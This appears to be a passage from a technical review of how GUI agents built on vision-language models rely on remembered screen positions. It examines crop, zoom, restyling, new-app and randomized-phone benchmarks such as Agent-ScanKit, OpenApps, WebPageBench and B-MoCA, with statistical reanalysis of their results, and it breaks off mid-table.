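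Agent-ScanKit did not test any foundation model before its GUI training, so it can't show how much of an agent's memorization came from fine-tuning and how much was already in the foundation model. Its table of foundation models does allow a partial comparison, because four of the agents started from Qwen2-VL-7B. With the target blacked out, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B kept 45.3% of its clicks in place, UI-TARS-SFT-7B kept 69.7%, OS-Genesis-7B kept 94.4% and Aguvis-7B kept 99.5%. Their shared starting point can't explain differences that large.

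The two OS-Genesis agents were built on models from different families, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL-2-8B, yet both kept clicking the old position after the crop, and no other tested agent did. The cause is therefore probably something the two agents share, such as their training data. It could also be their prompt, because Cheng and colleagues ran every agent with its developers' own prompt. Testing Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL-2-8B on the same crops with the same prompt would help settle the question.

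### Preferred positions on ordinary screens

*GUI-Primitives* tested for preferred positions without hiding the target. Its 994 items come in pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element but differ in the relation, such as "click the icon to the left of Save" and "click the icon to the right of Save". A model that always clicks the same place can get at most one item in each pair right.

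Of the 19 models, 15 did better on "left of" than on "right of", including the general models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. The average gap across all 19 was 16.9 percentage points. Clicks landed inside one of the two candidate elements 2.7 times as often when the target was the left one. When a click landed inside a candidate, it was the correct one 97.2% of the time for "left of" and 71.7% for "right of". The models therefore used the relation word but also favored the left.

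Since the pull appears in so many general models, GUI fine-tuning is an unlikely cause, but the test screens may contribute to it. Most are synthetic, with a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and a grid of tiles in the middle. Almost no model hit a target on the real screenshots, so nearly all the correct clicks behind the accuracy gap came from this one layout, where targets on the left may be easier to hit.

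OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a version of Qwen2-VL fine-tuned for interfaces, scored 28 points higher on "above" than on "below". The other models leaned slightly toward "below", by a margin that was not statistically significant across the group. *GUI-Primitives* suggests that OS-Atlas acquired its preference in GUI training, which is plausible because many toolbars and menus are at the top of the screen. However, the evidence comes from one model and 142 items, and the preference shows up only on the synthetic layout because OS-Atlas hit none of the real-screenshot targets. A comparison with Qwen2-VL-7B before GUI training would help, but that model got only 3.8% of all items right, about 38 clicks, which is too few to show a direction reliably.

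Models also sometimes clicked nearly the same place for both halves of a pair. In 37% of the pairs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed, its two clicks were within a tenth of the screenshot's shorter side of each other, even though the instructions asked for different elements. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 25%. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered (0, 0), a corner of the screenshot, on more than 40% of items. These general models fall back on a fixed answer, and memory of a particular interface can't explain the corner clicks.

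In *GUI-Primitives*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit the target on 22.0% of items with the correct screenshot, 6.5% with a blank canvas, and 14.8% with a screenshot from another item of the same kind. The paper rightly treats the drop as evidence that the model uses the screen. But the model kept two thirds of its score with the wrong screenshot, which suggests that targets on the synthetic screens appear in similar places often enough for the model to hit some by guessing their usual positions.

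### Where clicks go when position information fails

A vision-language model cuts an image into small patches and gives each one a code for its location, called a positional encoding. Without these codes, the model could identify what is on the screen but not where it is. In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the codes while testing how well Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B locate elements in ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software. If the models had guessed at random, their clicks should have spread over the screen.

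The clicks gathered around a few points instead. With shuffled codes, the average distance between predicted clicks, as a share of the screen's diagonal, fell from 0.40 to 0.16 for the smaller model and from 0.44 to 0.16 for the larger. Tao and colleagues compare these values to 0.52, the average distance between two random points in a square whose sides are 1 long. Since they measured click distances as a share of the diagonal, 0.52 should also be divided by the square's diagonal, which gives about 0.37. The shuffled clicks are still less than half as far apart as random ones. Shuffling brought the clicks closer together at every screen size except the smallest, 1920 by 1080, where it moved the 3-billion-weight model's clicks farther apart.

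The models' most common coordinate was 1024, with both normal and shuffled codes. With shuffled codes, the larger model's next most common coordinates were 1234 and 567, which look more like digits typed in order than like places where software designers put buttons. In one example with normal codes, the model gave 1024 as the horizontal coordinate of a target centered at 659. These results suggest that the preference comes from how the general model produces numbers as text. Qwen2.5-VL may have seen screenshots in its original training, but a familiar screen layout is a poor explanation for 1234.

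Writing coordinates as digits may encourage such errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BAMI* that the usual training loss rewards matching digits over being close on the screen. If the true coordinate is 789, the answer 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 pixels away, while 801 has three wrong digits and is 12 pixels away.

Tao and colleagues used the collapsed predictions to correct the model's normal ones. As the model writes each digit of a coordinate, their method lowers the probability of digits that the model also favors when the codes are shuffled. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 11.6% to 13.3% for the smaller model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the larger. Either the correction removes only part of the bias or most of the misses have other causes.

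### Errors that do not look like a remembered position

Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors by TianXi-Action-7B, a GUI grounding model, on ScreenSpot-Pro. For each error, they covered random parts of the screenshot 300 times and mapped where the clicks fell. They attributed 27 errors to confusion caused by similar regions or misleading wording, 10 to a small offset from the right element, and 7 to the model not recognizing the target at all. The other 6 fit no category. None of the categories covers clicks on a remembered position, although some of the confusion errors could be such clicks if the wrong element was also in a familiar place.

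Their error-correction method also depends on models reacting to masks. They cover the model's first answer and ask again to get a different element, then have another model choose among the proposals. Combined with repeated cropping, this raised TianXi-Action-7B from 51.9% to 57.8% on the benchmark. A model that kept clicking the covered spot, as OS-Genesis did, would produce no useful alternatives.

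*Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group as the shuffling study, scores how sharply a model's probabilities peak around the coordinate it gives. For UGround-V1-2B, a grounding model trained on interfaces, the score averaged 0.52 for correct clicks, 0.43 for near misses and 0.25 for the remaining responses, which include clicks on the wrong element. ShowUI-2B, another GUI model, showed the same order, with averages of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.40. An agent that had firmly memorized a position would probably click it with a sharp peak even when the target was elsewhere, so these averages suggest that uncertainty causes more wrong-element clicks than memorization does. However, the scores vary widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 0.3, and a minority of confident, memorized clicks would not show in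 an average. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the general model in the comparison, the three averages were almost the same (0.34, 0.34 and 0.32), so its score does not help identify wrong clicks.

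## Tests that change the scale or styling of the same page

Wang and colleagues' benchmark showed each model the same web page in several forms and checked whether it still clicked the right element. The forms differed by ordinary changes, such as browser zoom, smaller text and new site designs, that keep the target visible. By contrast, covering a button with a black block or cropping the page so that everything doubles in size produces a screen that no user would see.

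### One step in four versions

The benchmark has 390 steps from Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks. Each step comes in four versions. One is the original page, and another is that page at 70% zoom. For the restyled version, a script applies a random visual theme, such as neobrutalism (heavy outlines and flat colors) or glassmorphism (frosted-glass panels), and shuffles the order of the buttons. For the last version, the script cuts font sizes by a fifth, though never below 11 pixels, and keeps the layout.

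Wang and colleagues tested three related models, each with 7 billion weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the general model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is that model after further training on about 50 billion tokens of GUI data, with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B after reinforcement learning with a click reward. Wang and colleagues attribute any difference between the models to this later training, but each model also had its own prompt format, which may have affected the results.

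For every page, the models received one instruction that named the target and one that located it relative to a neighbor ("the button above 'Email'"). They answered each instruction both with and without writing out their reasoning first. That makes four comparisons per model for each alteration, or 12 across the three models, with 4,680 pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues scored hit rate, which is much stricter than the 14% tolerance in Agent-ScanKit.

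### Counting the answers that change

Each pair consists of one model's answers to the same step on the original page and on an altered page. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that go from hit to miss and $c$ the number that go from miss to hit. With $n$ pairs in total, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{net change} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

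The flip rate is the share of answers whose outcome changes in either direction, and the net change is the loss in hit rate. The last quantity, $\chi^2$, is the statistic for McNemar's test. If an alteration makes a page neither harder nor easier overall, an answer that changes is as likely to get better as to get worse, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. A $\chi^2$ above 3.84 means that a gap this large between them would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. When fewer than 25 answers change, Wang and colleagues calculate the probability exactly from the binomial distribution.

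Pairing a model's answers on the same page makes small effects easier to detect. At 70% zoom, UI-TARS-1.5's hit rate on direct instructions fell from 91.0% to 84.9%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (88.1 to 93.8 and 81.3 to 88.3). McNemar's test still gives a p-value below 0.001, because it excludes the many pages where the model hit the target both times or missed it both times.

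### Zoom lowered accuracy and restyling mostly reshuffled it

The table shows how many answers got worse, how many got better, and how many comparisons were significant. Each model has 1,560 pairs per alteration.

| Model | 70% zoom | Restyled, buttons reordered | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 147 worse, 83 better (2 of 4) | 120 worse, 97 better (1 of 4) | 98 worse, 75 better (0 of 4) |
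| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 169 worse, 79 better (4 of 4) | 132 worse, 105 better (0 of 4) | 79 worse, 85 better (0 of 4) |
| GTA1-7B | 169 worse, 79 better (3 of 4) | 126 worse, 118 better (0 of 4) | 90 worse, 73 better (0 of 4) |
| All three | 485 worse, 241 better (9 of 12) | 378 worse, 320 better (1 of 12) | 267 worse, 233 better (0 of 12) |

Zooming lowered scores on direct instructions by 3.6 points for GTA1, 3.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.2 for UI-TARS-1.5, though the drop for Qwen2.5-VL was not significant. On relational instructions, the drops were 7.9, 4.9 and 5.4 points, respectively. Restyling produced one significant result, a 2.8-point drop for Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions. This is weak evidence of an effect, because twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time even if restyling had no effect.

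Restyling changed almost as many answers as zoom did (14.9% against 15.5%). In the average zoom comparison, about 40 answers got worse and 20 got better, a net loss of 5.1 points ($\chi^2$ = 6.0). In the average restyling comparison, about 32 got worse and 27 got better, a net loss of 1.3 points ($\chi^2$ = 0.27). Reporting only average accuracy would hide most of the changes caused by restyling and make it look harmless.

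Many of the changed answers were probably close calls. On direct instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 missed 9.0% of the original pages. Restyling turned about half of those misses into hits and about 7% of the hits into misses. A theme can make a pale button stand out or enlarge its clickable area, and it can do the opposite to another button. A model that is unsure between two similar links may also choose the other one after a small change in the image. These gains and losses nearly cancel in the average, but they still matter to users, because an agent may fail after a redesign at a task it used to complete.

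Some of the instability may not come from the alterations. Wang and colleagues report two sets of results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5. Zoom made 169 answers worse and 79 better in one set, and 162 worse and 76 better in the other, and they don't explain the difference. If the model's answers vary a little from run to run, some would also flip when it saw the same original page twice. The benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens, so those flips can't be subtracted from the results.

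The restyling result counts somewhat against layout memorization. A model that chose buttons by their usual color or order should lose more correct answers than it gains when a script changes both. But the test was unlikely to reveal such a habit, because direct instructions name the target, and a model can follow "click the 'Submit' button" by finding the word. An agent in the middle of a task has to decide for itself that Submit is the right button, and it might then fall back on a familiar position. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many of the 390 targets moved when the script reordered the buttons.

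### Remembered positions or smaller targets

Wang and colleagues interpret the zoom results as a sign that models store absolute positions at a fixed scale. Their most direct evidence is the clicks at the target's old position, but they don't report how many there were or how often a wrong click would land there by accident. Zooming out moves every link up the page, so in a list of similar links, a model that mistakes a lower link for the target may click near the target's old position.

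The losses are too small for remembered pixel positions to explain most of the original hits. If the page shrinks toward its top left corner, a click at the old center of a button the size of Submit on the expense form still hits only if that center was within 140 pixels of the left edge and 47 pixels of the top. Pages that center their content shift less horizontally, but the vertical limit remains. A model that clicked purely from pixel memory would therefore miss almost everything below the top of the page. On direct instructions, the three models missed 7% to 11% of the targets they had hit before. Even if memory caused all of those misses, about nine in ten of the original hits didn't depend on it.

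On relational instructions, zoom turned 22% to 34% of the hits into misses, so memorization could explain more of the hits here. However, restyling turned 16% to 29% of the hits into misses and almost the same number of misses into hits. The models' general unreliability on these instructions is therefore a better explanation for most of the lost hits.

Smaller targets are a simpler explanation for the net loss. A model that always recognizes the Submit button, but whose clicks scatter vertically around its center with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, would hit the button 98.8% of the time when it is 40 pixels high and 92.0% of the time when zooming reduces it to 28 pixels. This 6.8-point loss involves no memory of the page and is close to UI-TARS-1.5's loss of 6.2 points. The 8 pixels are an assumption, but the scatter does not necessarily shrink with the page. Qwen2.5-VL and its descendants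 process the screenshot in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, so the zoomed button is only one block high.

Published scores also suggest that these models struggle with small controls. All three hit around 90% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding benchmark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the controls are much smaller relative to the screen, Qwen2.5-VL scores 27.6%, UI-TARS-1.5 42.0% and GTA1 50.1%. The professional programs in ScreenSpot-Pro are also less familiar and more crowded, so the gap doesn't reflect control size alone.

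Accuracy barely changed in the smaller-text version, but that result can't rule out the size explanation, because the buttons stay about as large as before and the text is easier to read than at 70% zoom. A 14-pixel label shrinks to 11.2 pixels in the smaller-text version and to 9.8 pixels at 70% zoom. A 12-pixel label shrinks only to 11 pixels, the minimum in the smaller-text version, compared with 8.4 pixels at 70% zoom.

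Several of the failures that Wang and colleagues show don't involve an old position. In one, the model's reasoning correctly places "Notifications" in the left sidebar between two other entries, but the coordinates it outputs point elsewhere. In another, a model asked for the "First Name" text box clicks the label above it. In a third, the model correctly identifies a "Done" button but clicks the wrong area of it, an error that would matter more with smaller targets.

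Zooming in would help separate the two explanations. At 130%, every target that stays on the screen is larger and most have moved, so a model held back by small targets should improve and a model that relies on old pixel positions should get worse. Adding a blank strip at the top of the page would move everything without changing its size. In Agent-ScanKit's crop test, which also enlarged the targets, most agents lost accuracy without clicking the old positions.

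Qwen2.5-VL is a useful comparison because it never went through the GUI training that produced UI-TARS-1.5. Its accuracy still fell at 70% zoom, by 4.1 points on average over the two kinds of instruction, compared with 5.8 for each of the other two models. GUI fine-tuning could account for at most the extra 1.7 points, and Wang and colleagues don't test whether that difference is more than chance. Qwen2.5-VL's pretraining data included some recordings of agents using software, so it may also have learned where things usually appear on a page. But if it lost accuracy for other reasons, such as target size, those reasons probably apply to the two models descended from it as well.

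### Apps that no agent had trained on

An agent can't have memorized a program that didn't exist when it was trained. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents on six new, small apps: a calendar, a messenger, maps, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. The agents attempted 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. Code then checked the app's complete state, so an agent succeeded only if it made the right change and no other. Each app came with a default look, a black-and-white theme, a dark theme and a version in Brush Script, a typeface that imitates handwriting. Four more versions changed the text, for example by translating it into German or adding misleading descriptions.

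The two commercial models' success rates varied little with the look of the apps. Averaged over all tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's ranged from 69% in the dark theme to 77% in black and white, and GPT-4o's from 78% in the default look to 84% in the handwriting font. Ullrich and colleagues report the spread between repeated runs but no significance tests, and part of these differences may be due to chance.

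Success rates varied more on individual tasks. GPT-4o forwarded a message correctly 7% of the time in the default look and 43% in the handwriting font, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 20% in the dark theme to 50% in black and white. But there were few runs, and rates such as 14%, 29% and 43% fit one, two and three successes in seven attempts, where a single run changes the result by 14 points. GPT-4o also did worst on this task in the default look, the opposite of what would happen if it relied on a standard appearance.

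Both models read the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, so their stability is little evidence of how well they would handle a new appearance from the image alone. In a smaller experiment on 12 tasks, Ullrich and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the screenshot. It succeeded 11% of the time in both the default and the dark theme, a rate so low that a change of theme could not have reduced it much. Both models have since had several successors, which may behave differently.

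Kimi-VL's swing between 63% and 4%, the most dramatic in the study, excludes tasks that the agent failed in every version of the apps. The 4% came from changes to the text, such as German or adversarial descriptions, so it is not evidence about the effect of layout or styling.

UI-TARS-1.5, which saw only screenshots, did depend strongly on appearance. It succeeded 41% of the time in the default look, 42% in black and white, 43% in the handwriting font and 5% in the dark theme. It also got stuck repeating the same actions nearly twice as often in the dark theme as in the default look. Ullrich and colleagues then ran it at three screen sizes, with these success rates:

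| Screen size | Default look | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

The collapse with the dark theme happened only on the largest screen. Memorized button positions can't explain it, because changing the theme doesn't move the buttons. Unfamiliarity with dark pages can't explain it alone either, because the model handled them well at 1280 by 720. Ullrich and colleagues suggest the dark theme's lower contrast as an explanation, but the colors are the same at every size, so low contrast could matter only in combination with the large screenshot.

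A test with popular fonts produced a similarly odd result. UI-TARS-1.5 completed all three to-do tasks in Inter and Open Sans but only a third of them in Roboto. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, lack of exposure to Roboto probably isn't the cause, since it is one of the most common fonts on the web and on Android phones.

Ullrich and colleagues also repeated each task within the same version of an app, which shows how much an agent varies when nothing changes. The zoom tests lack this comparison. For UI-TARS-1.5, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the variation across all versions was more than twice the variation within one, so the versions had an effect beyond run-to-run noise. The cause must lie in perception, in reading the text, or in general habits from other software. A habit such as treating a green button as the one that submits a form would be a kind of layout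 memorization, but a theme test can't distinguish it from trouble seeing the button.

### Swapping a single control

Themes and zoom change the whole page, while *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) changes one part at a time. It introduces six mock websites in Russian, including a hotel search and a rail ticket service, on which a configuration switch replaces one control with another that does the same job. For example, a traveler on the rail site can pick a date from a pop-up calendar in one version but has to type it into a date field in another. The instruction stays the same. The check for success also stays the same, because a program compares the site's log with the task's requirements, and both controls write the same entry to the log for a given date.

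Of the 152 tasks, 65 are handwritten originals and 87 are variants of 25 of them. Seventy variants each replace one control, 12 change only the color theme, and five each change three controls on the same screen. Emelyanov and colleagues also removed brand names, made the web addresses neutral, and invented new authors and titles for the bookstore to keep agents from recognizing a real site whose steps they might have memorized.

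A date picker is a good place to look for a memorized routine. An agent that learned from demonstrations to open the calendar and click a day would have trouble with a field that accepts only typing, even if it understood the instruction. The planned measure is one agent's success rate on the original tasks for one control minus its success rate on their variants. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published that difference for any of the 24 combinations of model and control software on their leaderboard. The published scores pool originals and variants, so they provide no evidence about memorization.

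A large difference would also need careful interpretation, because replacing the calendar changes the number of actions, the structure of the page and the positions of the elements below it, and typing a date takes a skill that clicking doesn't. Emelyanov and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the recorded steps of the two runs. Clicking where the calendar used to open, on a page that has only a text field, would show a memorized routine, but typing the date in the wrong format would not.

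The hotel site also has too few tasks for a statistically significant result on a single control. Each alternative control appears in five variants, one for each of five original tasks. Even if an agent solved all five originals and failed all five variants, the exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Six such pairs would give 0.031. To detect an agent's dependence on one kind of date picker, an experimenter would have to write more hotel tasks or pool several controls.

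## Phone agents imitating demonstrations on randomized home screens

Swapping a calendar for a text field tests an agent after training. Researchers have also varied the interface during training, starting years before large vision-language models could operate a screen.

### Small web tasks whose elements moved

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents complete web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Its MiniWoB benchmark consists of 160-by-210-pixel pages with tasks such as clicking a named button in a script-generated form. The button's position can change from one form to the next, so an agent can't reliably succeed by always clicking the same spot.

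*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu et al., 2018) added harder tasks, two of which vary a form, one by shuffling the order of its fields and the other by changing its layout. The agent reads the page's tree of elements and picks one to click or type into. Liu and colleagues trained the same network in two ways, each with ten demonstrations per task. The first was behavior cloning followed by reinforcement learning. The second, workflow-guided exploration, reduces each demonstration to a loose recipe ("click a text box, type something"), tries actions that fit the recipe, and trains the network on the attempts that succeed. The table gives success rates, including those of the recipes on their own.

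| Task | Cloning, then reinforcement | Recipes alone | Workflow-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with shuffled fields | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Form with varying layouts | 99% | 9% | 100% |

The 5% is what one would expect from an agent that had copied the order of the fields, but the same method handled changing layouts almost perfectly, and the paper does not explain the difference. Every method trained on varied forms, so the table compares ways of learning from demonstrations but can't show whether the variation helped. Measuring that would require an agent trained on one fixed form and tested on shuffled ones.

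Liu and colleagues did find a memorized routine in a task with up to 12 checkboxes. The agent trained with behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes and never succeeded, while workflow-guided exploration reached 84% success. They suggest that the agent learned to submit because that click occurs in every demonstration, whereas the boxes vary. If so, varying part of a task can make an agent rely more on the parts that stay the same.

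The Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, a catalog of these tasks, also includes one that uses different buttons in training and testing. This task is closer to a test of memorization, though the catalog lists it among the easy tasks meant for debugging.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, went on to generate whole practice websites. They argued that domain randomization may miss important cases and can't adjust the difficulty to what the agent can currently do. They trained a separate network to assemble sites from 40 building blocks, such as navigation bars and product carousels. Two agents attempt each site, and the generator's reward is the regret

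$$\text{regret} = \max\{R^A, R^P\} - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P)$$

where $R^A$ and $R^P$ are the agents' scores. If both score −1 on an impossible site, the regret is 0. If one scores 1 and the other −1, it is 1. The generator therefore profits from sites that one agent can solve and the other can't yet.

Agents trained this way beat earlier methods on unseen sites and succeeded more than 80% of the time on some tasks. A follow-up, *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, reports four times the success rate of the strongest competing method. Both projects were meant to produce agents that can handle unfamiliar and more complex sites. Gur and colleagues' generator chose which blocks to put on which pages, and its reward did not depend on whether an agent relied on a button's position.

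### Forty-five versions of a phone

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min et al., 2024) applied domain randomization, by then familiar from robotics, to phone agents that learn from demonstrations. The benchmark has 131 everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, on an emulated Android phone. A program checks whether the agent succeeded by reading the system's logs and settings, the app's data or the elements on the screen.

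The benchmark has 45 configurations, each a saved state of a virtual device. They differ in icon placement on the home screen, icon and text size, wallpaper, language and region, and whether the dark theme is on. Lee and colleagues used 35 configurations for training and kept 10 for testing. The training configurations all run on one phone model, the Pixel 3, and cover 12 combinations of language and region. The test configurations add three other phones, a tablet and three more language and region combinations, so a test configuration can be new in several ways at once.

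The random placement affects only the home screen. Inside an app, buttons move when the size setting, device or language changes. A different size setting can change the shape of the clock's time picker, and the list of all apps is alphabetical, so the Settings app moves when the language changes. An agent would find it hard to rely on remembered positions when opening an app, but easier once the app is open.

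For six of the longer tasks, the researchers recorded one demonstration in each training configuration, 210 in total. Two of these tasks set alarms. The others enter a formula in the calculator, dial a phone number, open the "add a language" page in the settings, and switch off topics in the Wikipedia app. Because each task occurs in every training configuration, the agent cannot infer the task from the wallpaper or language. This avoids the flaw in Xing and colleagues' robot simulation, where every task had its own camera viewpoints.

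### An agent with 378 places to tap

One of the agents that Lee and colleagues trained takes screenshots as input, shrunk to 128 by 256 pixels. An image encoder turns each screenshot into a list of 768 numbers, and a text encoder, which stays frozen during training, does the same for the instruction. An attention layer combines the two, and three further layers produce 385 scores, one for each possible action. The actions are taps on the 378 cells of a fixed 14-by-27 grid, four swipes, and presses of Android's back, home and overview buttons.

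This design encourages the network to learn positions because it outputs a screen cell. Each cell has its own output weights, so the last layer doesn't connect a Settings icon in one cell with the same icon in another. Behavior cloning raises the score of the recorded cell and lowers all the others. If the Settings icon never occupies a certain cell on the 35 training screens, training only lowers that cell's score for instructions about the settings. To tap the icon there in a new configuration, the network has to generalize from the other cells.

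The small input image also makes labels nearly illegible. A Pixel 3's screen is 1,080 pixels wide, so a label 40 pixels high shrinks to about 5 pixels. Labels would also be unreliable because they vary across a dozen languages and regions. The agent has to rely on the appearance and arrangement of the icons, and varying the layout can't teach it to read text that is barely legible in its input.

The agent could also fit the randomized training data without learning to find icons. Each saved state ties one arrangement of icons to one combination of wallpaper, language and size. An agent that recognizes the combination can recall where the icons are, much as a model could use a page header to choose among four memorized button positions. Training gave it many chances to memorize these pairings. The 128,000 training examples (4,000 updates of 32 each) came from at most 2,345 recorded screens,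 assuming the demonstrations stayed within the tasks' step limits, so each screen came up about 55 times or more on average.

### What 35 configurations achieved

The image-based agent opened the language page successfully more than 90% of the time in the training configurations but less than 60% in the test configurations. Its average success rate in the test configurations was at least 40% on each of the six tasks. Lee and colleagues report that it struggled most when an unseen configuration severely changed the screen's appearance.

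Memorizing the 35 training states would produce such a gap, but so would the new devices, which change the screen's proportions and the shapes of its controls. Task scores also magnify small errors. If the steps of a seven-step task succeed independently, an agent must get 98.5% of its steps right to complete 90% of tasks, and 92% right to complete 56%. The same drop could come from slightly worse clicking throughout or from failing to find one icon at the start. Lee and colleagues don't report where the wrong taps landed, though that information might have distinguished these causes.

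The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from comparing agents trained on different numbers of configurations. The agent opened the language page in 23% of test attempts after training on 7 configurations, and in 53% after training on 35. Success tended to rise on the other tasks too. The language-page percentages match 7 and 16 successes in 30 attempts, the total that ten test configurations and three runs would give. With so few attempts, the improvement is believable but its size is uncertain.

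The larger training set had five times as many configurations as the smaller one, but also five times as many demonstrations (210 versus 42, according to the paper's appendix). This makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. The same difficulty applies to the web agents trained in TimeWarp on several versions of a site.

Variety is still the more likely cause, because a new configuration would show the agent much more that it had not seen than a second recording of the same task in the same saved state. The second recording would contain nearly the same screens and taps, particularly as Lee and colleagues asked the demonstrators to work as efficiently and consistently as possible. A fair test would compare seven configurations recorded five times each with 35 recorded once, using the same number of training updates. It would also help to vary one feature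 at a time, because the 28 extra configurations changed icon positions, wallpapers, sizes and languages together, and any of these could have produced the gain.

### Failures that pixel positions cannot explain

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a second agent, Llama-3 8B, on the same 210 demonstrations using a rank-8 LoRA. It reads a text list of the screen's elements and answers with an element's number. The agent completed the alarm tasks in test configurations that resembled the training ones, but failed on the language and Wikipedia tasks in most test configurations. It did not cope with Korean or with the tablet.

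This agent reproduced the recorded actions accurately but had limited success when it operated the phone itself, even in the training configurations. Lee and colleagues observed that it could not recover from its own mistakes. One wrong tap leads to a screen that appears in no demonstration, so imitation has not taught the agent what to do there. The image-based agent probably fails some test attempts the same way, whatever caused the first mistake.

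They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding agents for completing a task or a step of it. Agents trained to open Gmail in ten configurations improved in the test configurations as training went on. Another agent practiced dialing 911 in a single configuration, with a reward for each correct step. It reached the highest possible score there but failed in a slightly different configuration. This was only one task and one test configuration, but it shows that an agent trained by trial and error on an unchanging screen can also fail when the screen changes.

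### GPT-4o and the moved icons

The benchmark also includes models not fine-tuned on its demonstrations. The table gives their success rates over all 131 tasks in three test configurations. In the first, every app the tasks need is on the home screen. The second rearranges the icons and changes their size, and the third also changes the wallpaper and sets the language to Korean. All three models read only the text list of elements.

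| Model | Standard | Icons and size changed | Wallpaper and language changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 48.9% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o while changing one feature at a time. Moving the icons hurt performance the most. Enlarging icons and text hurt it more than shrinking them, and changing the language had relatively little effect, especially when switching to French.

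GPT-4o's performance losses can't come from pixel positions memorized in fine-tuning, because it had not trained on these demonstrations and chose elements by number without seeing the screen. The simpler explanation is that the task became longer. With the icons rearranged, some apps were no longer on the home screen, and the agent had to swipe to the full list and search it. Tasks that only open an app allow four steps, which leaves little room for a search. GPT-4o sometimes tapped the Walmart icon instead of searching when it needed Wikipedia, which was missing from the home screen.

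A fine-tuned agent may lose accuracy when icons move because of the same difficulty, so the loss is evidence of memorization only if it exceeds that of an agent without fine-tuning. B-MoCA doesn't allow a clean comparison because GPT-4o and the image-based agent differ in nearly everything, including their inputs. Adding screenshots to GPT-4o's input lowered its average score on the six longer tasks from 41% to 33%, so its scores are weak evidence of how a capable image-based agent would handle moved icons.

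Demonstrations could mislead GPT-4o even without fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues put three examples in the prompt, its average on the six tasks rose from 41% to 49%, but its score on the Wikipedia task fell from 30% to 20%. The agent often repeated the last action of an example whatever step it had reached, a kind of routine memorization that lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. One recorded example ended with a tap on element 74, a number that could belong to a different app on another phone.

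### Phone agents after 2024

B-MoCA's figures don't apply directly to the phone agents of 2025 and 2026, many of which start from vision-language models and write a click as text instead of choosing among 378 cells. In Cheng and colleagues' crop test of such agents, the two OS-Genesis models showed strong position memory but AgentCPM-GUI-8B did not, so training on demonstrations doesn't always produce it.

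Cheng and colleagues altered screens only after training, so their results can't show whether more varied recordings would have fixed the problem in the OS-Genesis agents. Sun and colleagues' MAGNET relies on a memory of icons and routines. Neither group compares a phone agent trained on a few configurations with one trained on many, so we can't tell from their work whether B-MoCA's gain came from variety or from the larger number of demonstrations.

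## Shuffled and restyled pages as fine-tuning data

B-MoCA's demonstrators had to record every task again in each of the 35 training configurations. Producing varied screens takes much less work if a script can alter saved pages. Wang and colleagues wrote such a script, GUI-DR, and used it to build their benchmark of zoomed and restyled pages and to generate training data. They fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the altered pages, hoping that it would lose less accuracy when a page changed, but none of their mixes of training data had that effect.

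### From a saved page to a training item

GUI-DR works on steps from Mind2Web. Each step comes with the action, a description of the target element, its rectangle, and an archive of the page. The archive is a single file containing the page's code, styles and images, so a browser can rebuild the page offline and a script can still change its elements. GUI-DR processes a step as follows:

1. It opens the archive in a browser controlled by Playwright, a browser automation tool.
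2. It alters the page as in the benchmark, with a new theme and shuffled elements, a 70% zoom or smaller text. For smaller text, it also loosens the rules that clip text at the edge of its box.
3. It finds the target again and records its new rectangle.
4. It finds the nearest element that a user could click or type in, and works out whether the target is above, below, left or right of it.
5. It fills in two instruction templates, a direct one that names the target and a relational one that locates it by its neighbor.
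6. It takes the screenshot.

The table shows these rules applied to the expense form from earlier. The Submit button has a 14-pixel label, and a Cancel button of the same size is 150 pixels to its left. The assumptions are that the shuffle swaps the two buttons in the restyled version and that the page shrinks toward its top left corner in the zoomed version. The direct instruction is always "Click on 'Submit' button".

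| Version | Submit's rectangle | Label height | Relational instruction | Old click at (1100, 640) |
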